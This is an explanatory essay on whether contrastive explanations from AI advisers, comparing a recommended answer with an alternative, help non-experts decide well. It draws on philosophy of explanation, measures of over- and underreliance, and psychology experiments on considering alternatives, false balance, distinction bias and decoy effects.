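# Contrastive explanations and whether comparing two answers helps non-experts decide

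## What a contrastive explanation is and how its effect on decisions is measured

A contrastive explanation gives the reason why one thing is the case rather than a stated alternative. Philosophers of science developed the idea largely in the 1980s, and it was taken up in the late 2010s by researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people. Designers of an AI adviser can have it give one answer with reasons, or have it compare that answer with an alternative and explain the difference. Many people who ask an AI for advice could not reliably answer the question themselves, and the AI is sometimes wrong. The comparison should therefore be judged by whether it helps these non-experts decide correctly and catch the AI's mistakes, and whether it leaves them about as confident as they should be.

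In an experiment by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), reported in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, an AI recommends pilates for a fictional character named Natalie. She is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes exercising indoors and in groups. A single-answer explanation only gives reasons for pilates: it is gentle enough for her present fitness, it builds both strength and flexibility, and people usually do it in groups and can do it indoors. A contrastive explanation compares pilates with an alternative, called the foil. Here the foil is resistance training, which many people would choose for her. According to this explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility, and Natalie wants both. It doesn't mention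 intensity or the indoor setting.

### Why P rather than Q?

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that every why-question includes a contrast, even if it is unstated. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, quotes his formula that a why-question asks why "P in contrast to (other members of) X", where X is a set of alternatives. Shan gives the example of a sample of copper that burned green. Someone who asks why may want to know why it burned green rather than yellow, why it burned at all, or why this sample burned and others did not, and each question needs its own answer.

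In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton asked what a contrastive explanation must contain. He opens with a famine in India. The drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to stock food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Both caused the same famine, and which of them explains it depends on the foil, the alternative it is compared with.

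Lipton held that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite an actual difference between the two cases, in the simplest form a cause of P with nothing corresponding to it on Q's side. He rejected the view that it is enough to explain P and note that P ruled out Q, because the explanation changes when the foil, Q, changes. High altitude may explain why Johnson rather than Christie won a race, if only Johnson runs well at altitude, but fail to explain why Johnson rather than Williams won, if Williams is a high-altitude specialist too. David Lewis had proposed a better condition, that the explanation cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, but Lipton found this too weak. Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979, and the invitation from Monash seems to explain it. If Oxford had invited him as well, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's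 condition, since it would never have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice.

By this standard, much ordinary AI advice doesn't explain why one option is better than another. Being able to do pilates indoors is a reason for Natalie to do it, but not a reason to prefer it to resistance training, which people also do indoors. Lipton admitted that his account was too simple. Real cases usually differ in more than one respect, and he left open what an explanation needs when the differences favor different options. Natalie's choice is one of these cases. Even after an explanation cites the differences, someone still has to weigh muscle against flexibility.

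A larger problem arises when the philosophical account is applied to advice. Someone who asks "why P rather than Q?" assumes that P happened and Q did not. In the famine example, the famine did happen. But an AI's recommended answer may be false, and a fluent adviser can usually still find some difference in its favour. The philosophical account therefore doesn't show that a contrastive explanation will help anyone find out whether P is true, so this has to be tested by experiment.

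The idea reached explainable AI mainly through Tim Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which appeared in a journal in 2019. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that most AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. The first of his four main findings was that explanations are contrastive. His running example is a system that sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. Asked why it labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, the system need only point to the eight legs, since beetles have six, and can ignore eyes, wings and stingers. The answer depends on the foil. Beetles and flies both have six legs, so to explain why it chose beetle instead of fly, the system in this example would have to cite the number of eyes.

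Miller drew two practical lessons. A contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one, because the adviser needs only the difference and not every cause of P. And a person who states a foil thereby shows which part of the matter they do not understand. He also noted that most existing systems that took up contrastive questions did not give contrastive answers. They set out two complete explanations and left the person to find the difference. (Miller later went further, and proposed that AI advisers give evidence about the options without recommending any of them.)

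Miller's claim that people request only contrastive explanations is stronger than the philosophy supports. Someone may want to know what makes a flame green without wondering why it isn't yellow, and Shan concludes that philosophers have not established either that all scientific explanations are contrastive or that none are. Miller himself reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people ask plain why-questions out of curiosity and contrastive ones when something surprises them. *Why this and not that?*, a formal treatment of the subject from 2025, likewise links contrastive questions to an expected outcome that did not occur. A doctor who had one drug in mind and sees the AI recommend another already has a foil. A non-expert who knows nothing about the subject may have no expectation, and then the AI must supply the foil.

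### Five forms of advice that people confuse

Several kinds of advice present more than one possible answer, and papers use their names interchangeably. They differ most in whether the reader learns which answer the AI ranks first.

| Form of advice | What a reader might see about Natalie | Does the reader learn the AI's own answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | Pilates rather than resistance training, because pilates does more for flexibility | Yes |
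| Two-sided explanation | A case for pilates and a case for resistance training, with no verdict | No |
| Second opinion | Pilates from the AI, and a separate answer from another model or a person, which may agree or differ | Yes, and the other adviser's answer too |
| Several outputs from one model | A shortlist of pilates and resistance training | Only if the list shows an order or probabilities |
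| Counterfactual explanation | Had Natalie wanted only to build muscle, the AI would have recommended resistance training | Yes |

Researchers sometimes use "contrastive" for the two-sided form. Buçinca and colleagues apply the word to a fact-checking study in which a language model argued both that a claim was true and that it was false. Readers of those paired arguments get no verdict and must judge between them, whereas the reader of the explanation about Natalie gets a verdict and sees the foil only as the rejected option. This difference is also why Buçinca and colleagues doubt whether results on second opinions, or on showing a model's top two predictions, carry over to contrastive explanations. Those methods also bring two options to mind, and in some situations they make people less likely to accept wrong advice, but an explicit argument for one option over the other might weaken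 that effect.

Counterfactual explanations are the hardest to distinguish from contrastive ones. According to *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, a contrastive explanation describes why one event occurred but not another, while a counterfactual one describes the smallest change to the input that would have produced the other output. Yet *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) classifies statements of the form "if your data had looked like this, you would have received that score instead" as contrastive, and *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) notes that people often confuse the two. Part of the confusion arises because some philosophers call the foil a "counterfactual". Miller distinguishes the foil, which is an outcome that did not happen, from the counterfactual in a theory of causation, which is a situation in which the cause is missing.

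With only two possible outcomes, contrastive and counterfactual explanations are nearly the same. If a bank's model either grants or refuses a loan, the foil for a refusal can only be a grant, so nobody has to choose it. Any change to the application that reverses the refusal must also produce a grant. If income was the deciding factor, "we refused because your income is below the threshold" and "with an income above the threshold you would have got the loan" carry almost the same information. With seven exercises to choose from, the two explanations can differ. The smallest change to Natalie's profile that moves the answer away from pilates might lead to swimming, and a person who had resistance training in mind would learn nothing about resistance training from that.

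Even with two outcomes, a difference in purpose remains. A counterfactual describes how the AI would have behaved, but someone deciding whether to take its advice needs to know whether the advice is good, and even a perfectly predictable adviser can be wrong. Miller uses the word "justification" for an account of why a decision is good, as opposed to how the system arrived at it. The text about Natalie is partly a justification and partly an account of how the system arrived at its decision. A predictive model supplied the dimensions on which the two exercises differ, and a language model turned them into prose and added some common-sense knowledge.

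### Measuring the effect on decisions

The simplest measure is decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, 20 of them with novices, and found that 16 measured accuracy. Accuracy does not show where the mistakes come from, so researchers split the cases by whether the AI was right. Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept, and underreliance is the share of its right answers that they reject.

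Either can fall while the other rises, and because the AI is usually right more often than wrong, a fall in overreliance may lose more correct decisions than it gains. Here are made-up figures for 100 questions with two possible answers each, where the AI is right on 80 and wrong on 20.

| How people meet the advice | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Underreliance | Overreliance | Decision accuracy |
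|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer explanation | 76 | 14 | 5% | 70% | 82% |
| Contrastive explanation | 64 | 8 | 20% | 40% | 76% |
| Accepting everything unread | 80 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 80% |

The contrastive explanation cuts overreliance from 70% to 40%, but it leads people to reject 12 more good answers and only 6 more bad ones. They end up less accurate than if they had accepted every answer unread. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanation could improve their decisions. The AI accuracy at which two presentations lead to equally accurate decisions is their break-even accuracy. An experiment that reports only overreliance therefore doesn't show whether the explanation helps people decide.

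The rate at which people follow the AI is even less informative about how well they decide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and people who follow it two times in three. Their accuracy is 100% if they override the AI exactly when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they follow its wrong answer and reject one of its two right ones.

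Studies also differ in which cases they count. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, a person who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer without relying on it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and defines overreliance as switching to the AI's answer when it is wrong. This choice can change the figure a lot. Suppose the AI gives ten wrong answers. A person had already made the same mistake on four of them, and switches to the AI's answer on two of the other six. Overreliance is 60% across all ten cases but 33% across the six disagreements.

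Counting disagreements requires people to decide before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that deciding first itself reduces overreliance, and that people tend to dislike it. The measurement therefore changes the behaviour, and results from such experiments may not hold for someone who just asks a chatbot and reads the reply.

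People are well calibrated when their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence should be correct. A common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

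Suppose someone answers three questions with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and gets only the last one wrong. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, so the score is 0.41 ÷ 3, or about 0.14. If a persuasive explanation raises their confidence to 0.95 on all three without changing any answer, the squared errors become 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.9025. The score worsens to about 0.30, although accuracy is still two out of three. Confidence of 0.5 on every question would have scored 0.25. The score measures more than calibration, so a person with confidence of two-thirds on every question would match their hit rate exactly but still score 0.22. This is worse than 0.14 because they gave the wrong answer the same confidence as the right ones.

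In one of the three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people the AI's prediction improved their accuracy, and adding an explanation then raised their confidence without improving accuracy further. Whether the extra confidence does harm depends on how confident people were to begin with, since someone who was underconfident may end up better calibrated.

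Decision time is how long a person takes over each decision. A comparison is likely to slow people down because it gives them a second option to think about, and Buçinca and colleagues note that methods that make people think harder about advice often take more time. But a contrastive explanation can also be the shorter text, as it is for Natalie. People weigh the effort against what a right answer is worth to them, so a delay that a patient choosing a treatment would accept may be too long for someone checking the tone of an email.

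The last measure, later unaided skill, is how well people decide on new cases once the AI is gone. It can be low even when accuracy with the AI is high, because someone who copies a good adviser can score well without learning anything. Buçinca and colleagues report an earlier experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which recommendations with explanations left people no better at deciding for themselves, even though the explanations contained facts they could have learned from. For this reason, Buçinca and colleagues scored learning separately from accuracy in their own experiment with 628 participants, though only over the short term.

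## The case for showing an alternative

Supporters of contrastive explanations point out that people who are given one plausible answer tend to ask how well the evidence fits it, and forget to ask how well the same evidence would fit another answer. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) describe the psychologist Koehler's account of this, in which a person temporarily assumes that the answer is true, then searches for and interprets evidence on that assumption. A single-answer explanation encourages this. A reader who checks the reasons for recommending pilates to Natalie will find that each one fits, but may never ask which of them also fit resistance training.

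Naming an alternative should help with this. According to Miller, people want to know why P rather than Q, so an explanation that leaves out Q doesn't answer their question. Buçinca and colleagues add that a contrast can address the person's own mistake. Someone who would have picked resistance training for Natalie learns what is wrong with that choice, whereas a list of the merits of pilates doesn't address their reasons for making it. Seeing an alternative should also make people less ready to accept the first plausible answer. Most of the evidence concerns this last point, and it comes largely from psychology experiments that didn't involve AI.

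### What people say they prefer

If people naturally want contrasts, they should prefer explanations that contain them. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) tested this with 698 laypeople in the United States. Each participant read one of six scenarios in which an AI system had made a decision about them, such as refusing a loan, warning of a heart condition or recommending a film. They then ranked six explanations of the decision. One listed every cause. Three were short contrastive explanations, which compared the participant with someone who got the opposite outcome, with their own earlier situation, or with a hypothetical version of themselves (the counterfactual form). The last two pointed to similar people who got the same outcome.

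The complete explanation came first overall on every quality participants judged, including how understandable, useful and trustworthy it was. Contrasts did better in some situations. People who were refused a loan preferred the counterfactual explanation and the comparison with a successful applicant. When a driving app predicted a late arrival because of snow, a comparison with the usual snow-free trip did about as well as the complete explanation. Some participants wanted no comparisons at all, and others objected only to being compared with other people.

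The complete explanation was also the longer one, so these rankings don't show that people dislike contrasts. Participants found it harder to pick out what mattered in the complete explanation, but they said it helped them understand the decision better. They may just have wanted more information. The contrasts were also between people or times rather than between two candidate answers, such as pilates and resistance training.

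More importantly, the survey measured perception, not accuracy. Participants made no decisions, and the instructions told them the AI was reliable, so they had no mistakes to catch. Ahn and Alikhani call for future work to measure how well people decide. Their data also give a reason not to use popularity as a substitute. About a fifth of the participants justified their rankings with particular features, often ones they already believed were important. One wrote that "income matters". If people like explanations that agree with them, they may poorly rate a contrast that corrects a misconception, even when it helps them most.

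### Making people doubt their first answer

The best-known evidence that considering contrary reasons improves judgment is about how confident people are in their answers. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, the volunteers chose an answer and said how likely it was to be right. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer.

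Without the reasons, people were right 62.9% of the time but averaged 72.0% confidence, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. With the reasons, they were right 66.9% of the time and averaged 69.7% confidence, which reduced the gap to 2.8 points. Their Brier score improved from 0.246, hardly better than answering "50%" to everything, to 0.209. The fall in overconfidence was statistically significant, but the rise in accuracy was not, so the exercise may not have improved people's answers.

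A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons mattered. This time people chose an answer first, then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. The calibration score below is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, so lower is better.

| What people wrote after choosing | Score on questions without reasons | Score on questions with reasons |
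|---|---|---|
| One reason for their answer | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| One reason against it | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| One of each | 0.012 | 0.006 |

Only the reason against the chosen answer made a significant difference. Koriat and colleagues had predicted that a supporting reason would have no effect, because people think of those anyway. They argued that people become overconfident partly because they neglect evidence against the answer they have chosen. Ratings from the first experiment fit this account. Confidence rose with the strength of the first reason people gave for their chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66), but had no relation to the strength of the first reason they gave for the rejected one.

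The result is weaker than its reputation, though. Writing one contrary reason cut overconfidence only from 7.4 to 5.2 points, a drop that could have been due to chance. People who wrote one supporting and one contrary reason improved by as much as those who wrote only a contrary one, but less consistently. The large effect came from the first experiment, where people had to search for all the reasons on both sides and could spend about three minutes on each question.

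*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people assess new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their first impression of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This suggests that the opposite possibility doesn't occur to people, even when they mean to be fair. The researchers brought it to mind either with an explicit instruction or with materials that made it more noticeable. Using such materials is closer to what an AI does when it shows a foil. However, the experiments measured bias, not whether people reached a correct answer.

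Hirt and Markman asked whether the alternative has to be the opposite. They started from the explanation bias, in which people who explain how an outcome might come about then think it more likely, even when they know it is hypothetical. In their first study, 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, whose answers to a test showed no link between taking risks and success. Students then rated the link on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive). The mean rating was 10.1 among those who had explained why risk-takers might do well, 5.9 among those who had explained why they might do badly, and 8.2 among those who had explained nothing. Students who explained two different relationships gave mean ratings between 8.2 and 8.9, whichever two they had explained. This suggests they were not averaging the two explanations, because those who explained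 a positive link and no link did not give higher ratings than those who explained a negative link and no link.

Their third study shows what makes an alternative effective. They recruited 115 baseball fans in the early summer of 1993 and asked most of them to explain how the Montreal Expos might win their division. Some then explained how another team might win it.

| What people explained | Their estimate of the Expos' chances | Confidence in that prediction (0 to 13) |
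|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 8.1 |
| The Expos winning | 69% | 9.5 |
| The Expos, then the Cardinals | 45% | 7.8 |
| The Expos, then the Cubs | 51% | 8.0 |
| The Expos, then a team of their own choice | 45% | 7.5 |
| The Expos, then the Marlins | 64% | 9.2 |

The Cardinals and Cubs were plausible winners, but the Marlins were a new team that almost everyone expected to finish last, and explaining how they might win had almost no effect. Explaining a plausible rival also led people to consider teams beyond the two they had explained. Fans who explained the Cardinals or the Cubs put the Phillies in second place on average, while those who explained only the Expos put them third. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. Hirt and Markman conclude that a plausible alternative makes people realise that the outcome is less predictable than they thought, so they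 start to imagine other possibilities. This is the best support for the idea that showing people a rival answer stops them from settling on the first plausible one.

Two further results favour showing alternatives to non-experts. Among fans who explained only the Expos, those who knew less about baseball were swayed more. In a study of predictions about a football game, explaining a single outcome also affected knowledgeable students less than others. If a single explanation most influences people who know little, they have the most to gain from something that counteracts it.

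### What people learn from a comparison

A comparison can also help people use information they would otherwise ignore. In an experiment that the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee published in 1996, people said what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, $24 against $20. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 against $19.

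Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. The number of entries becomes easier to judge beside a dictionary with 20,000. Non-experts often have the same difficulty with an AI's reasons. Natalie learns little from "Pilates improves flexibility" if she doesn't know how much other exercises improve it.

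But the comparison only helps people interpret the features on which the two options differ. The torn dictionary's 20,000 entries would have seemed few next to a dictionary with 40,000. So an AI that chooses the foil also influences which reasons seem important. The experiment shows that comparison changes judgments, but it doesn't show that comparison makes them more accurate, because a dictionary has no correct price.

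In an experiment published in 2000, Thompson, Gentner and Loewenstein had management students read two cases that illustrated the same negotiating principle. Some students compared the cases and worked out what they had in common, while others gave advice on each case separately. In a face-to-face negotiation afterwards, the students who had compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the principle. None of the others had drawn a parallel between the cases, although both appeared on the same page. Dedre Gentner, a psychologist who has studied how comparison helps people learn, argues that people who compare two cases match up their parts, which helps them see the structure the cases share despite their different details.

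This supports Miller's complaint about systems that give two complete explanations instead of the difference. If students missed a parallel on a single page, readers of two long explanations may well miss the difference between them. The finding also gives some reason to hope that contrasts improve later unaided skill. But the students compared two examples of one principle. A contrastive explanation compares two competing answers to one problem, so a person who learns why pilates suits Natalie better than resistance training has still seen only one case.

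Two answers can also be better than one because their errors may cancel out. Suppose an event happened in 1700 and someone guesses 1710, then 1680. The second guess is further off, but the average of the two, 1695, is closer than either. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested this with 101 students, who estimated the dates of 40 historical events. Half of them then made a second estimate with no special instructions. The others had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a new one on that basis. Averaging the two estimates reduced the error by 4.1 percentage points for the students who had looked for reasons they were wrong, but by only 0.3 points for those who had just guessed again. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's reduced it by 7.1 points.

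The advantage of arguing against oneself may come from how the researchers measured it. They took each student's median improvement across the 40 questions. White and Antonakis reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*. They point out that students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer on 20% of the questions, so their improvement on those questions was exactly zero, and more than half of these students had a median improvement of zero. When they instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, the students who guessed again and those who argued against themselves both improved by 5.1 years. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* that the instruction was meant to get people to change their answers, but they accepted that its added benefit depends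 on the measure. Averaging two estimates does help, but it is uncertain whether deliberate disagreement adds anything.

Error cancellation is a poor argument for contrastive explanations because options such as pilates and resistance training can't be averaged. Even with numbers, averaging helps only if the two estimates have different errors, and an AI's foil is an answer that the same AI has already ranked lower. The larger gain from averaging in another student's estimate supports getting a second opinion more than it supports contrastive explanations.

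### When the AI supplies the alternative

In nearly all of these experiments, people made the case for the alternative themselves. If an AI assistant makes it for them, whether they still benefit depends on what caused the benefit in the experiments.

If the problem is that alternatives don't come to mind, an assistant that shows one may help more than any instruction to think of one, because the reader doesn't need the discipline to come up with it. The volunteers in *Reasons for Confidence* found it hard to argue against their own answers. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people they had asked for a contrary reason, because these people wrote only or mostly supporting ones. Someone who knows little about the subject will find this harder still. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) note that writers have urged people to consider alternatives for a very long time, apparently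 with little effect on how people judge.

But people may benefit because they build the case themselves, in which case reading a finished one could achieve little. The baseball study only partly tests this. Assigning fans the Cardinals or the Cubs worked about as well as letting them choose a team, so people don't have to think of the alternative themselves, but the fans still had to write the explanation. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied a situation closer to taking advice. Their subject was anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have been given. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it. The number came from someone else, as an AI's recommendation does, but the people listing arguments against it had enough expertise to think of some.

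*Known Unknowns* (2015) mentions, among other ways to reduce overconfidence, the established method of appointing one member of a group as devil's advocate, who supplies an alternative and argues for it. An AI that shows a foil in a contrastive explanation does something similar, but it explains why the alternative is worse instead of defending it.

The difference matters because almost everything that reduced overconfidence or bias in the psychological evidence made people take the alternative seriously. A contrastive explanation may mention a strength of the foil, as Natalie's does, but usually to argue that other points outweigh it. Similarly, when people in *Reasons for Confidence* wrote one reason for their answer and one against it, the reason against was often secondary, for example merely qualifying the reason for. Koriat and colleagues then had another 44 people write one reason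 for each answer before choosing, and found no improvement in calibration. A counterargument that the AI has already answered may help even less than these weak ones helped the people who wrote them.

A foil could also end up like the Marlins. Fans who explained how that team might win remained almost as sure of the Expos as if they had considered no rival. An AI that compares its recommended answer with an obviously bad one, or argues very persuasively against a good one, might leave people just as attached to its recommendation. That does no harm when the AI is right. When the AI is wrong, people see an alternative and still accept the mistake. (Producing alternatives can even backfire and strengthen people's belief in their first answer.)

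Finally, the baseball fans and the students in the firefighter study had no reason to believe the outcome they were explaining, because the researchers had picked it. Any belief they gained by explaining it was bias, so a second explanation helped by returning them to about what they would have believed without explaining anything. An AI's recommendation, by contrast, carries information. If an AI is right 80% of the time and a non-expert alone would be right 55% of the time, a foil that completely removed the AI's influence would lead to 25 fewer correct decisions in every 100 than following the AI. The classic experiments could not test whether an alternative weakens people's trust in wrong advice more than in right advice, because they had no adviser who was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

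## The case for giving one answer

People make fewer correct decisions when they doubt an accurate adviser, so supporters of a single answer want the AI to state the answer it rates most likely and back it with something the reader can check, such as a passage from a reliable source or the steps of a calculation. They argue that two arguments side by side can look equally strong even when the AI has good grounds for preferring one. A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a false one, so the second argument may persuade people who should have ignored it. Comparing answers also takes time that people could spend checking the evidence.

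### Equal space for unequal answers

Journalists who quote one expert on each side of a question can leave readers thinking that experts disagree when nearly all of them agree. Critics call this false balance. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether false balance still misleads people who know how expert opinion is divided. He showed 402 people in the United States a statement about economics and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. For example, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side, and Koehler told them how he had picked the comments.

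When nearly all the economists accepted a statement, people who read the two comments perceived less agreement among the panel than people who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference when the economists were divided. In similar experiments with film reviews, the effect was modest and not always statistically significant.

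Suppose an AI makes a case for each of two answers and adds that it is 93% sure of one of them. Koehler's result suggests that readers may still think the question is more open than it is.

People can believe that experts disagree without believing the wrong answer themselves. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, measured both beliefs in 714 Americans. Some of them read a mock news article in which climate scientists presented evidence that humans are warming the planet and contrarian scientists then rejected it. On average, these readers put the scientific consensus at 63.5%, compared with 68.9% for people who read no article and a real figure of about 97%. Their own acceptance of climate change was also slightly lower, but the difference could have been due to chance. However, the paper also describes an experiment by McCright and colleagues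 in which falsely balanced articles did reduce acceptance of climate change. In three experiments by Imundo and Rapp (2021), contrarian views lowered the agreement people perceived among experts even when the consensus view appeared beside them, and the contrarian's expertise made no difference.

Stating clearly where the evidence lies helps a great deal. Participants who read about the 97% consensus before the balanced article estimated it at 86.1%, well above the estimate of people who read nothing. This is consistent with Koehler's finding that comments lowered participants' judgments even though they all had the real figures. Most people in the climate experiment had underestimated the consensus, so learning the real figure raised their estimates by more than the article lowered them.

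False balance is a stronger objection to two-sided explanations than to contrastive ones. If an AI is right nine times in ten but gives no verdict, a reader who cannot judge between two well-written cases will be right about half the time. A contrastive explanation keeps the verdict and gives the foil less prominence. It may still create some unwarranted doubt, but none of these experiments tested that. They also used questions on which the researchers considered the experts right, whereas an AI's preferred answer is sometimes wrong, and the added doubt is useful in those cases.

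### How a comparison can mislead

People who see two options together can also give too much weight to the differences between them. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of poems they had written on campus. Some compared four possible sales figures and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy each would make them. The others considered only one figure.

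| Copies sold | Happiness when students compared all four figures | Happiness when students saw only this figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 80 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 160 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 240 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Students who compared sales figures expected 240 sales to make them far happier than 80. Those who saw a single figure were about equally happy with 80, 160 or 240. Hsee and Zhang argue that people who see a single amount can usually tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good. A comparison makes differences in degree stand out, although they may matter little to someone who later lives with only one option.

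Another of their experiments shows how this can lead to a worse choice. Students in China could write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Of those who saw both offers, 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. But among students who were given one of the two without choosing, those who wrote about a success were much happier. They averaged 2.4 on a scale from −4 to 4, while those who wrote about a failure averaged −0.7. The size of the chocolate made no detectable difference to how much they enjoyed it. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* and reproduced the poetry result. However, *Distinction Bias*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed.

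A contrastive explanation could mislead Natalie in the same way. If it shows that one exercise builds slightly more muscle than another, the difference may seem decisive only because she sees the two side by side. Non-experts are probably the most at risk. Hsee and Zhang found that comparing made no difference when they replaced sales figures with grades from a professor, which students know how to judge.

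However, these were predictions of happiness. When a question has a checkable answer, such as which of two rivers is longer, a small difference can settle it. The music dictionaries in Hsee's earlier experiment also show that a comparison can bring out a feature people ought to consider. But non-experts have trouble knowing whether a difference that stands out also matters.

Even an option that nobody wants can change a choice. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) had 153 business students choose between products such as beers, cars and television sets. One beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100. Another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Neither was better on both price and quality, so the choice depended on how much a person cared about quality. The researchers then added a decoy, a third beer that cost $1.80 and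 had a rating of 40. It was worse than the other $1.80 beer but still cheaper than the $2.60 one.

The decoy adds no information about the original two beers, and students chose decoys only about 2% of the time. Yet adding a decoy that was similar to one option but worse raised the share of students who chose that option by an average of 9.2 percentage points across all the products. In one case, a car's share rose from 44% to 66%. This pattern became known as the attraction effect.

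One possible reason is that the decoy widens the range of ratings. Without it, the beers' ratings run from 50 to 70, so the better beer's 20-point advantage covers the whole range. With a decoy at 40, the advantage covers two-thirds of the range, and with a decoy at 30 only half, so it may seem less important. But if this were the full explanation, the more extreme decoys should have raised the favoured option's share more, and both kinds raised it by about 13 percentage points. The decoy may also give people an easy reason to choose the option that beats it.

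An AI could produce the same effect by choosing a weak foil. If it compared pilates with a gentle stretching class that did less for both strength and flexibility, pilates would look clearly better. Natalie might then become more confident that pilates was also better than resistance training, although she had learned nothing about resistance training.

Later research suggests that the danger is narrower than it first seemed. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies with realistic options, such as drinks that people could taste, and found no attraction effect. They then offered people the same gambles in two formats. When they gave the chances of winning as numbers, adding a decoy doubled the share of people choosing a risky gamble, from 14% to 28%. When they showed the chances on a shaded wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. Yang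 and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the effect and found a reliable effect in only 11 attempts.

The attraction effect is a reason to be careful with tables in which an AI scores each option out of ten, but it is a poor objection to contrastive explanations in general. Such tables are common, and they closely resemble the materials that produced the effect. The experiments measured preferences, though, so they can't show how often a decoy leads people to a wrong answer.

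### When looking for alternatives backfires

Some designers might avoid these problems by having the AI give one answer and ask readers to think of alternatives themselves, but that can also go wrong. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once one knows it. In their second experiment, 79 students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and most also read who had won. Some then listed ways the other side might have won, and all estimated how likely they would have thought the result if they hadn't known it.

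| What students read and did | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Read no result and listed nothing | 48% |
| Read the result and listed nothing | 58% |
| Read the result and tried to list 2 ways it could have been different | 54% |
| Read the result and tried to list 10 ways | 68% |

Listing ten alternatives made the students more certain of the result they had read. They found the task hard, and Sanna and colleagues think the students took the difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have ended differently. Two further sets of experiments support this account. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, contracting their brow muscles while considering alternatives was enough to make people more certain of the known outcome. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, the effect disappeared among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

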